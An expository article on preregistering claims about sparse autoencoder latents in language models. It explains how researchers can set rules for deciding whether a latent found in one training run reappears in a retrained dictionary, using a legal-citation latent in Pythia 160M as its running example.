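# Preregistering claims about sparse autoencoder features that change between training runs

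## Sparse autoencoders, preregistration, and when a feature has to be found again

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can describe. Preregistration means writing down a hypothesis, the data and the analysis, with a date that others can check, before running the test. A researcher might inspect one part of a trained SAE, form a hypothesis about what it responds to, and preregister that hypothesis. But the part belongs to one training run. A second run on the same model produces a partly different set of parts in a different order, so it may be unclear which part, if any, the registered claim refers to.

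### From activations to latents

Researchers train SAEs because single neurons are poor units of explanation. Many neurons fire in several unrelated contexts, a property known as polysemanticity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the common hypothesis that this happens because a network has more properties to represent than it has neurons, so each property gets a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron, and the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few properties are present at once. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover these directions.

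Write h for the activation vector at one layer of the model on one token of text, a list of d numbers. The SAE has n latents, with n usually much larger than d. Its encoder computes an activation for each of them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Row i of the matrix W_enc is the encoder vector of latent i. The SAE takes the dot product of that row with h, adds the i-th entry of the bias b_enc, and passes the result through a nonlinearity σ. In the simplest case σ is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Latent i "fires" on the token when z_i is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

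ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Column i of W_dec is the decoder vector of latent i, so ĥ is a bias plus a weighted sum of the decoder vectors of the latents that fired. The full set of latents in one trained SAE is its dictionary. The basic design has been stable, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes the same encoder and decoder and a loss with the same two parts.

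Those two parts are reconstruction and sparsity. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small over a very large sample of text. Error alone would not yield useful parts, since with more latents than dimensions there are endless ways to rebuild h, most of which use a great many latents at once. The older way of forcing sparsity is to add a penalty on the total size of the latent activations:

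L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values in z, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents, called L0, but the gradient of a count is zero wherever it is defined, so they use L1 instead. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) explain that because the L1 penalty grows with the size of each activation, it pushes every positive activation toward zero, including those the reconstruction needs. They instead set σ to the TopK function, which keeps the k largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. They then trained on squared error alone, and could choose the number of active latents directly instead of tuning λ to reach the average they wanted.

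The choice of activation function affects what a claim about firing means. Suppose k is 2 and four latents have the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 before TopK. The latent at 0.6 does not fire because two others have larger values. On another token it may reach 0.6 again while the other latents reach only 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and it fires even though its own value is the same. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) removes this dependence by replacing TopK, after training, with a JumpReLU, a function that passes a latent's value whenever it exceeds a fixed threshold, whatever the other latents do. If a registration refers only to "firing", a later tester could use either function, and the two can give different firing rates for the same latent on the same text.

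Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. They saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. Their largest dictionary, trained with countermeasures on GPT-4 activations, had 16 million latents, of which 7% were dead. A dictionary's nominal size can therefore overstate, sometimes badly, how many latents researchers can make claims about.

### The latent and the feature it stands for

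Much of the literature uses "latent" and "feature" as synonyms, which does little harm in conversation but a good deal in a preregistration. A latent is a numbered unit in one trained SAE. A feature is the property of the input or the model that the latent is taken to represent. Cunningham and colleagues use separate notation for the unknown network features g_j, which make up the activations, and the dictionary features f_k, which the SAE learns. They hope that every g_j has some f_k close to it, but even if it does, that doesn't identify which k to look at. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that many researchers prefer "latent" for the learned unit because "feature" already has several meanings, and they concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature.

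A latent's description usually comes from another language model. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4 read passages on which the latent fires and wrote a short description. A model then used only that description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Their table of the first five latents in one dictionary, in what they call an arbitrary order, includes number 1-0004, "legal terms and court case references", with a score of 0.19. Anyone who registered 1-0004 as "the legal feature" on that basis would be relying on a loose guess. Sharkey and colleagues treat all such descriptions as hypotheses until someone has validated them.

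A high score for a latent's description shows that the latent tracks something in the text, but not that the model uses it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs in which some components stayed frozen at random values, and found that both produced latents with accurate descriptions at comparable rates. Researchers therefore have to state in the registration whether they are making a claim about what a latent tracks or about what the model uses.

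For a concrete case, take an experiment by Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same text in the same order. Only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights, was different. In the seed-1 dictionary, latent 5888 has the automatic description "Abbreviated geographical or institutional references, usually in the context of legal citations". The description scored 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average was 0.72, in a check over 100 passages on which the latent fires and 100 on which it does not. A researcher might register this:

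> Latent 5888 of the seed-1 dictionary fires on legal citations. In a new sample of court opinions, it will fire somewhere in at least half of the citations and in at most one in twenty sentences without a citation.

The thresholds are illustrative; the latent is real. The words "of the seed-1 dictionary" carry much of the weight, because the number 5888 has no meaning outside that file. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the n latents. Replace W_enc with P W_enc, b_enc with P b_enc, and W_dec with W_dec Pᵀ. The latent activations become Pz, the same values in a new order, since ReLU treats each entry separately and TopK picks the largest values wherever they stand. The reconstruction becomes W_dec PᵀPz + b_dec, and because PᵀP is the identity matrix, this is exactly the old ĥ. Error and L1 penalty are unchanged too. Training therefore has no reason to put a legal-citation latent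 at position 5888 rather than at any other, and the random starting weights settle where it ends up. (ReLU networks allow a further change that leaves the function alone, which is to scale a latent's activation up and its decoder vector down by the same factor. The standard recipe rules it out by holding decoder vectors at length 1.)

Latent 1817 in the seed 1 dictionary responds to adverbs of frequency such as "often". It closely matches latent 66 in the seed 2 dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Paulo and Belrose assigned every latent in one dictionary a partner in the other so as to maximise average similarity. Their method paired latent 5888 with latent 6649, described as "Punctuation marks", at a similarity of only 0.44. They selected this pair to show that a well-described latent can lack a good counterpart, so it should not be treated as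 typical.

Seed 1 has other latents similar to 5888. Latent 12314 responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and latent 21463 responds to definite articles and other words common in legal and formal prose. If a registration described its target only as "the legal-citation feature," at least two of the three latents would fit.

### What a preregistration fixes

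*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) is the standard account of preregistration in natural language processing (NLP). Researchers enter their plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which timestamps it. On the AsPredicted form, they state whether any data exist yet, the hypothesis, the outcome and how they will measure it, the conditions, the exact analyses, the rules for excluding observations, and the sample size. Fixing the sample size prevents them from continuing to collect data until the result looks right. Researchers may depart from the plan if they list and explain the changes in the final paper. Unplanned analyses are also welcome if they are labelled "exploratory".

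Preregistration is meant to remove choices that look harmless one at a time. Someone testing latent 5888 without a plan would have to decide whether "Id. at 45" is a legal citation, whether a very faint activation counts as firing, and whether to include footnotes. Each choice could reasonably go either way. A tester who makes them after seeing the activations can reach or miss the thresholds without doing anything that feels dishonest. A more blatant version is to rewrite the hypothesis to fit the outcome, which is called HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known).

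An independent party needs to record the date of a preregistration. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes preregistrations frozen in a private repository with a cryptographic hash, and acknowledges that no outside party timestamped them. A reader can use the hash to check that a copy is unaltered, but needs something like a public registry to check when the original was written.

A registered report adds peer review of the study plan to preregistration. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, describe two stages. Reviewers first assess the question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. If the journal approves them, it grants in-principle acceptance, a commitment to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the protocol and interpret the evidence fairly. After the study, reviewers check compliance and conclusions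 but may not reopen debate about the methods. The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* page gives early review and acceptance regardless of results as the minimum requirements for a registered report, and lists over 300 participating journals, including PeerJ Computer Science. Machine learning has mostly not adopted the format, and according to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI venues do not require preregistration of experiments.

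Chambers and Tzavella report an analysis of psychology papers in which 4% of regular articles failed to confirm their first hypothesis, against 56% of registered reports. They warn that authors with guaranteed publication may test riskier ideas, so selective reporting need not explain the whole gap. Registered reports are still attractive for claims about latents, because a result like "we retrained the dictionary and could not find the latent" otherwise tends to go unpublished.

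### The dispute in language technology

Van Miltenburg and colleagues found only four papers that mentioned preregistration in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. They saw no deep obstacle to the practice, because an NLP experiment resembles a social science experiment with models as its subjects. They argued that preregistration is still useful when a dataset has been public for years, provided nobody has yet seen the system's output on it. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) responded in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* with a dialogue between two fictional philosophers, in which the sceptic makes many of the better arguments.

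One of his objections is that a researcher can explore a dataset privately, see which hypothesis holds up, and register that one for a test on the same data. The strict remedy, registering before data collection, would allow only one study per dataset. The objection applies directly to SAEs, since researchers nearly always describe a latent by reading text on which it fires. Here, though, the remedy is easy to follow, because courts keep publishing opinions and a registration can restrict the test to those that appear after its date.

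His point about negative results is harder to answer. One good implementation is enough to show that a technique helps, but showing that it doesn't help would require trying every implementation. Likewise, a single new dictionary with a convincing counterpart to latent 5888 proves that the latent can return, but no number of dictionaries without one proves that it never will. The registrant can avoid this problem by predicting how often the latent will return over a stated number of training runs, but must then pay for those runs.

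Søgaard and colleagues also worry that preregistration would favour safe hypotheses, let people claim ideas before doing the work, and make researchers defend predictions they had registered. They propose it only for confirmatory research where a false positive would be harmful, such as legal or medical decision support. Elsewhere in NLP, they argue, researchers can repeat experiments and correct mistakes quickly.

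That last argument looks weak here. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) considers a blunt form of it, that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. It replies that low cost makes registration necessary, because expense no longer limits how many variants a researcher tries. A dictionary of 32,768 latents is an extreme example, since anyone free to choose the counterpart of latent 5888 after looking at the activations has that many candidates and would probably find one that fires on some kind of legal text. The paper also notes that a plan can fix metrics and decision thresholds instead of being built around a significance test, which suits SAE research better. But Søgaard and colleagues are right that browsing a dictionary to see what is in it doesn't need registration, as long as the work is honestly labeled.

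### Three kinds of later test

How much a registration has to specify depends on what will have changed by the time of the test.

In a frozen-dictionary test, only the text is new. The tester loads the archived weights, runs fresh court opinions through Pythia 160M and records the activation of latent 5888. The file and number identify the latent, so the test checks only the claim about when it fires. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, ran a preregistered study of this type on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. He named the exact public dictionary (from the Gemma Scope collection, layer 12, about 16,000 latents) and used it unchanged on 390 passages from Wikipedia. He predicted that holonomy, a measure of how much activation space twists around a small loop, would be greater on planes spanned by two active latents than on planes that paired an active latent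 with an inactive one, but it was smaller. Anyone can load the same decoder vectors, so a different set of latents can be ruled out as the cause of the reversal.

Richards also fixed four possible verdicts in advance: corroborated, falsified, inconclusive, and undefined, which applied to comparisons the data could not support. One of his three hypotheses was undefined. This verdict matters even more once the dictionary changes, because a claim about a latent that nobody can find has been neither corroborated nor falsified.

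A retrained-dictionary test uses a new SAE on the same model. The old weights may be lost, which is the clearest argument for archiving them, or the tester may want to know whether the finding was an accident of one run. Latent 5888 in the new dictionary is unrelated to latent 5888 in the old one, so the tester has to find the old latent's counterpart before testing anything. The search will often fail. By the criterion that Paulo and Belrose used, only 42% of latents had a counterpart across their two seeds. A tester who accepted the assigned partner anyway would test latent 6649 on the court opinions, find that it detects punctuation, and wrongly declare the legal-citation claim false. Because the model has not changed, a missing counterpart must be due to the new dictionary's seed, size, sparsity or training text, rather than to the model having lost the feature. Sharkey and colleagues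 cite a case in which the training text was the cause. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them.

New runs are a fair test only if nobody has looked at them beforehand. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep through pretraining, reserved three seeds before training with them, then left the trained models unexamined for a later registered test. Those seeds were for the language models, but a registrant can reserve SAE seeds in the same way.

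A changed-model test also changes the model, which may be a later checkpoint, a fine-tuned version, or another model altogether. If a latent is missing, the new dictionary may have failed to pick up the feature, or the new model may no longer represent it. A single new dictionary is not enough to tell which. Comparing vectors may also be impossible. The activations that Cunningham and colleagues studied have 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, and cosine similarity is undefined for vectors with different numbers of dimensions, so the tester has to compare how latents fire on the same text. In an intermediate case, the study that swapped TopK for JumpReLU first trained its SAE on the base version of GPT-4o and then continued training it on activations from the chat version. A latent carried over this way keeps its number, but its vectors may have moved, so the tester still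 needs to check whether it represents the same feature.

The registrant may not know which model the test will use. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) treats this as an advantage and has researchers register before the confirmatory model exists. The plan must define which models are eligible and how to choose among them, precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies. A claim about a latent also needs a similar rule for the dictionary. Otherwise, a tester with the right model could train several SAEs on it and report only the one with a latent that fires on legal citations.

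## Setting a rule for when two learned features count as the same

A matching rule is a fixed procedure for picking a candidate match for an old latent in a retrained dictionary and deciding whether the two count as the same. Researchers compare latents by their weight vectors, the tokens they fire on, or how removing them changes the model. These methods can give different results for the same pair, so the registrant has to choose one before anyone sees the new dictionary.

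### Comparing weight vectors

The rule that takes the least compute uses only decoder vectors. The tester scales them all to length 1, then computes the dot product v · wⱼ of the registered latent's vector v with each vector wⱼ in the new dictionary (j = 1, …, n). Because the vectors have length 1, these dot products are cosine similarities. The tester declares a match if the largest one reaches a threshold θ. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) applies this nearest-neighbour rule to several language models with θ = 0.7.

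Under this rule, two old latents can have the same counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm, which Paulo and Belrose used to pair latent 5888 with latent 6649, prevents that, because no two latents can share a partner. But the pairing with the largest total similarity may leave some latents with a worse partner. Suppose two old latents, A1 and A2, have these cosines with two new ones:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
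| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The nearest-neighbour rule matches both old latents to B1. The Hungarian algorithm maximises total similarity, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 (0.6 + 0.8) rather than A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 (0.9 + 0.1). A1 then fails at a threshold of 0.7, even though B1 points in nearly the same direction. Whether A1 passes therefore depends on A2, which a registration about A1 would never mention. Latent 5888 may have lost a closer partner in this way. Paulo and Belrose found that when a latent had a nearer neighbour than its assigned partner, that neighbour was already assigned to another latent.

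The choice of rule makes little difference over a whole dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules and got almost the same set of matched latents, with an intersection over union (the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.978. But a registrant's single latent could be one of the exceptions. For one latent, the nearest-neighbour rule is easier to write down and check. A registrant who worries about crowding can also require the old latent to be the new latent's nearest neighbour. In the example, this condition accepts A1 and rejects A2.

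Both rules ignore the encoder, which determines when a latent fires. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) copied SAEs trained on image models, shuffled the encoder vectors and their biases among the latents, and left the decoder vectors in place. Each latent in the copy had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its original but fired on different inputs. Li then removed each original latent from the model's activations and, separately, its copy. A decoder-only rule would have accepted all 640 pairs, but the two removals did not have nearly the same effect in any of them.

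Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule for this reason. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. This rule gives their figure of 42%. They chose the threshold after looking at the data. Pairs on which the two matchings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, and pairs on which they disagreed averaged 0.33. The threshold is close to the average for agreeing pairs, so some latents with the same partner in both matchings still don't count as shared.

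The encoder condition can greatly change the result. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits. In one of their standard configurations, 48.28% of latents had a nearest neighbour with a decoder cosine above 0.7, but only 1.74% met the strict rule. Paulo and Belrose report that their own figure hardly changes when nearest neighbours are used instead of Hungarian pairing, which suggests that most of the strictness comes from the encoder condition rather than one-to-one pairing. If a registration specifies only "cosine above 0.7", the later tester can choose between two very different standards.

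### Why a dictionary's average is not a verdict

Much of the literature reports a single similarity score for two whole dictionaries. The mean maximum cosine is the average, over all latents in one dictionary, of the cosine with the nearest neighbour in the other. The pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, averages over a one-to-one pairing instead:

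PW-MCC = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′_π(i))|

Here aᵢ is a decoder vector in one dictionary, a′ⱼ is one in the other, and π is the pairing that makes the sum largest. Despite its name, the score compares decoder vectors and does not correlate activations. Song and colleagues reach about 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language-model activations, and they recommend routinely reporting the score alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

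This is good advice for comparing ways of training SAEs. But a score of 0.80 could mean that every latent has a partner at 0.80, or that two thirds have perfect partners and the rest have partners at 0.40. A registrant making a claim about latent 5888 needs to know how closely that particular latent matches its partner.

A low score can also be misleading. Song and colleagues built synthetic data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents on it. The dictionaries scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against one another. With twice as many latents as features, several latents can match one feature about equally well, and each run learns a different selection. An old latent may then have no match in the new dictionary even though both dictionaries contain the feature it represented.

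The absolute value in the formula counts two latents with exactly opposite decoder vectors as a perfect match. This makes sense in general dictionary learning, where coefficients can be negative. But the activations of ReLU and TopK SAEs are normally never negative, so latents with decoder vectors v and −v can only push the reconstruction in opposite directions. Jedryszek and Crook also take absolute values, but when judging a single latent, the registrant should specify the signed cosine.

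A dictionary's average similarity is still a useful check on the new training run. If the new dictionary as a whole is barely more similar to the old one than expected by chance, we can learn little about latent 5888 from its absence.

### What a cosine of 0.7 allows

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6 degrees. Since 0.7² is 0.49, 49% of one vector's squared length lies along the other vector, and the rest is perpendicular to it.

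One consequence is that matches do not carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose A has a cosine of 0.7 with B, and B has a cosine of 0.7 with C. If all three vectors lie in one plane, with B in the middle, the angles add up. By the formula for the cosine of a sum,

cos(A, C) = 0.7 × 0.7 − √(1 − 0.49) × √(1 − 0.49) = 2 × 0.49 − 1 = −0.02

A can therefore match B, and B match C, while A and C are perpendicular to within about one degree. This can happen if one group replicates a finding in a retrained dictionary and a later group matches its own dictionary to the replication. The claim could end up referring to an unrelated direction even though both matches passed the rule. Comparing every new dictionary with the archived original prevents this. Matching through an intermediate dictionary would require a cosine of about 0.92 at each step to give the same guarantee.

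A latent that blends two directions can also meet the threshold. A decoder vector halfway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it counts as a match for both. A specific latent that has absorbed part of a general latent's role can count as a match in this way.

Even so, a cosine of 0.7 is a substantial match. In Paulo and Belrose's table of examples, latent 14931 of the seed-1 dictionary has a partner at 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees, and the automatic descriptions of both latents are about percent signs. Unrelated directions hardly ever come that close in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. When d is 768, the width of GPT-2 small, the standard deviation is 0.036, so 0.7 is about 19 standard deviations from zero. A random direction's best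 match among n latents has a cosine of roughly √(2 ln n / d). For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, this formula gives 0.16, and a more exact calculation gives a little under 0.15.

No calculation singles out 0.7 between these two extremes. Gerasimov and colleagues varied θ and found that a higher threshold left fewer latents that recurred in nearly every run, but the ranking of the SAE types they compared didn't change. The threshold therefore matters fairly little for comparing SAE types, but it can decide the result for an individual latent. A latent whose best match is 0.72 counts as recurring at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.75, and a tester could reasonably choose either, so the registration has to fix the number.

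### Measuring against chance

The chance level depends on the number of dimensions and the size of the dictionary, so a raw similarity is hard to interpret without it. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. After more than a thousand passes through the data, the mean maximum cosine levelled off at 0.73, which was 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. Random dictionaries therefore score about 0.30 in that setting, twice the figure for GPT-2. Reconstruction error had stopped improving by the twentieth pass, but the dictionaries were still no more alike than random ones at that point.

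*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, from the ICML 2026 workshops, reports the same pattern for SAEs trained with little compute on stored activations. Reconstruction can look converged while the similarity of decoder vectors stays within 1.5% of the random baseline. If random dictionaries scored 0.150, for example, the trained ones would score at most about 0.152. Longer training raised the agreement between decoder vectors, but agreement in activations and in function lagged behind. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that a new dictionary is a fair place to look for an old latent. The study recommends reporting reconstruction together with decoder similarity relative to chance, agreement of activations on held-out data, and a check against ground truth or downstream behaviour. The same abstract also appears under the title *Reconstruction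 Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, so the two should count as one piece of evidence.

Random directions are a rather easy baseline to beat because the decoder vectors of a trained SAE form clusters, and a crowded dictionary might offer close matches more often. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline that keeps the clusters. It multiplies one trained dictionary by a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates all the decoder vectors together. This preserves the angles between them but removes any correspondence with the other dictionary. No pairing with a rotated dictionary reached 0.7.

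This rules out crowding alone as the source of their matches. But the rotation also removes something that two real dictionaries share, which leaves another possible source. Activations at one layer vary much more in some directions than in others, and two SAEs might both crowd into the high-variance directions without learning the same features. Li tested this more directly by training surrogate SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, which kept those directions but removed the finer structure. He then matched latents from ordinary SAEs to latents in the surrogates and compared the effects of removing them. In two settings with 2,560 pairs each, a single pair passed. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the architecture but replaced the trained GPT-2 with a randomly initialised one. Over a wide range of thresholds, the share of latents that recurred in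 nearly every run fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of those latents could still score well.

A chance baseline can also supply the threshold. For each sparsity level, Lim and colleagues computed how similar a latent was to its best match among several random others, and used the 95th percentile of those values as the threshold instead of 0.7. In their least reproducible SAEs, this raised the share of matched latents from 1.0–4.4% to 12.6–15%. The latents in each additional pair are more similar than chance would predict, which is a much weaker property than being the same feature. A registrant can reasonably use a chance baseline to show that the chosen threshold is well above chance, but should choose that threshold on other grounds.

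### Comparing when latents fire

The registered claim about latent 5888 concerns its firing, so it makes sense to compare firing directly. The tester runs the same text through the model, records both latents' activations on every token, and computes the Pearson correlation r between the two lists. The correlation is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant, and near 0 if the latents fire on unrelated tokens.

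Lim and colleagues checked matching by decoder cosine against the correlation between latents' activations. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M from three seeds and took the latents that had a match at a cosine of 0.7 or above in both other dictionaries. On held-out text, these latents and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90. They also correlated each latent with its second-best match in the other dictionary, with its nearest neighbour in its own dictionary, and with a random latent that fired about equally often. The median for these alternatives was at most 0.03. If the 0.7 threshold had been matching latents that merely pointed in nearby directions, the second-best match should have fired on many of the same tokens, and it did not. Agreement was slightly higher in crowded regions, where confusion seemed most likely, with a median of 0.95 for the most crowded tenth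 of latents and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth.

This is the best evidence so far that a decoder cosine of 0.7 usually identifies the right latent, at least in SAEs of this kind. But half of the matched pairs are below the median, and the figures for the alternatives come from the same favourable group of latents. Adding a minimum correlation to the rule takes little extra work once the tester has the activations. Lim and colleagues tried requiring r ≥ 0.5 in both partner dictionaries, and the method for predicting which latents recur, their main result, worked about as well as before.

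The text used for the comparison has to contain enough firings. Lim and colleagues excluded from their predictions any latent that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, because statistics on such rare events are unreliable. The comparison text should also differ from the text used in the confirmatory test. Otherwise, if latent 5888 fires on citations in the new court opinions, the latent that correlates best with it will tend to do so too, and the matching rule will have helped produce the result that the test is meant to check. A broad sample of ordinary text, archived with the registration, avoids this problem.

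Activations can be compared by measures other than correlation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores agreement between dictionaries separately from agreement between activations, and measures the latter by intersection over union and by squared-error distance. For a single pair of latents, intersection over union would be the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. It ignores how strongly they fire, so it suits a claim that is only about whether they fire. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, match latents from different layers of a language model, where decoder vectors are less directly comparable. They represent each latent by the 500 hidden states on which it is most active, shortlist the 25 candidates whose hidden states have the closest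 averages, and then compute how far one set of hidden states would have to move to become the other. This compares only the strongest activations, so two latents could match even if one also fires weakly on half of all punctuation.

### Comparing what happens when a latent is removed

Two latents that fire together may still affect the model differently. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations establish that matched latents respond to the same inputs, but that only an intervention could establish that they have the same causal role. If the registered claim is about what the model uses, the matching rule should include an intervention.

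Li's output test is the most fully specified rule of this kind. Ablating a latent means subtracting its contribution, its activation times its decoder vector, from every token at one layer, and letting the rest of the model run on what remains. Write δ for the resulting change in the model's output and δ′ for the change when the tester ablates the matched latent instead. The output error is

ε = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

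with both sums running over the same set of images. The pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the original change. Li fixed this bound before measuring his three main settings.

In each setting, he trained five SAEs on a layer of the image model DINOv2 or SigLIP and tested 2,560 pairs from the Hungarian pairing. The share that passed was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. When he reassigned the matches at random among the sampled latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed. All the passing pairs in these settings had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed.

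A little algebra makes such failures less surprising. Li also defines a cheaper layer error, which compares what the two latents add at the edited layer without running the rest of the model. For decoder vectors of length 1 it equals

1 + s² − 2scρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and s is the overall size of the second list relative to the first. Even with the most favourable s, which is cρ, the error cannot be lower than 1 − c²ρ². Keeping it to 0.25 therefore requires cρ to be at least 0.87. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 can never meet that bound, even if the two latents fire on exactly the same tokens with exactly the same strength. If the activations have a cosine of 0.90, the decoder cosine has to be at least 0.96.

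The layer error predicted the output test's results well, getting 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs wrong in each setting. It took about 0.01 seconds per pair at layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with about one second to run the later layers. Li added it after scoring his planned comparisons, so it deserves somewhat less trust than the output test, although it did almost as well on new images and on a second sample of latents. It can also be wrong about an individual pair. One pair still had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451 on images not used to select it.

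These SAEs differ from those in most language-model studies. At layer 6 of DINOv2, an average of 552 latents were active on each token, and that setting had the fewest close matches. The procedure transfers to legal citations in Pythia, but the pass rates may not. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a closer comparison, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, an anonymous 2026 submission to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. According to their summary, it tests several matching methods, including cosine and optimal transport, by ablating latents and substituting one for another.

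A failed output test does not always count against the registered claim. The claim about latent 5888 is only that it fires on citations, and a new latent could do that just as reliably while writing a somewhat different direction. Requiring equal effects would then discard a good counterpart. For this claim, a decoder threshold and a minimum correlation seem about right. A claim that removing the latent makes the model worse at completing citations needs the ablation rule.

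### Shared seeds and shared data

Every rule so far assumes that the two dictionaries come from independent training runs. If the runs share a starting point, latents can match for reasons unrelated to the language model.

Paulo and Belrose report that other researchers had used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2, with the public Gemma Scope dictionaries, and had found good agreement. Paulo and Belrose then learned from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which made Gemma Scope, that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed. They concluded that the agreement probably depended on the shared seed.

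With the same seed and the same shape, latent i starts with the same decoder vector in both SAEs. Suppose training moves it in perpendicular directions in the two runs, until its cosine with the starting vector is 0.85 in each. The two final vectors then have a cosine of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, and pass the threshold even though the movements were unrelated. A latent that training never moves would match itself perfectly. In independent runs the numbering is arbitrary, so a matched latent should have the same number in both dictionaries only about once in n cases. If many matches have identical numbers, the runs probably started from the same weights.

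A shared data order is harder to detect. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all changed the initial weights but fed the training data to every run in the same order. This isolated the effect of initialisation, as they intended, but the shared order may also have steered the runs towards similar solutions. Lim and colleagues think this probably contributed to the high average similarity of their nearest neighbours (between 0.75 and 0.80, depending on the model), but they did not test whether their matches survive a reordering. In Li's experiments, the seed set both the initial weights and the order of the tokens, but his pass rates can't be used to estimate the effect of a shared order because he used other models and a stricter test.

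An outside laboratory that retrains the dictionary later will almost certainly train on the data in a different order, and perhaps on different text. Agreement rates from runs that share a data order are therefore likely to be higher than the rate that laboratory would find. A registrant who trains extra dictionaries to check a matching rule should change the seeds for both the data order and the weights, and record both.

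## Estimating how often a feature returns under a new random seed

A latent's reappearance probability is the chance that an independently trained dictionary contains a match for it. It depends on the matching rule, model, layer, dictionary size, sparsity and amount of training. Anyone preregistering a test on a retrained dictionary needs at least a rough estimate of this probability, because a latent that returns in three runs out of ten will usually be missing from the new dictionary, leaving nothing to test. Most published figures describe whole dictionaries rather than single latents, and they range from 2% to more than 90%. Part of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted, so nobody should apply the figures to a single latent without checking how they were calculated.

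### How unevenly latents return

Paulo and Belrose obtained their figure of 42% from one pair of Pythia 160M dictionaries. They then trained seven more with new seeds and the same data order, and compared all 36 pairs by the same strict rule, which requires both the encoder and decoder vectors to match. For each of the nine dictionaries, they found that an average of about 35% of latents had no match in any of the other eight.

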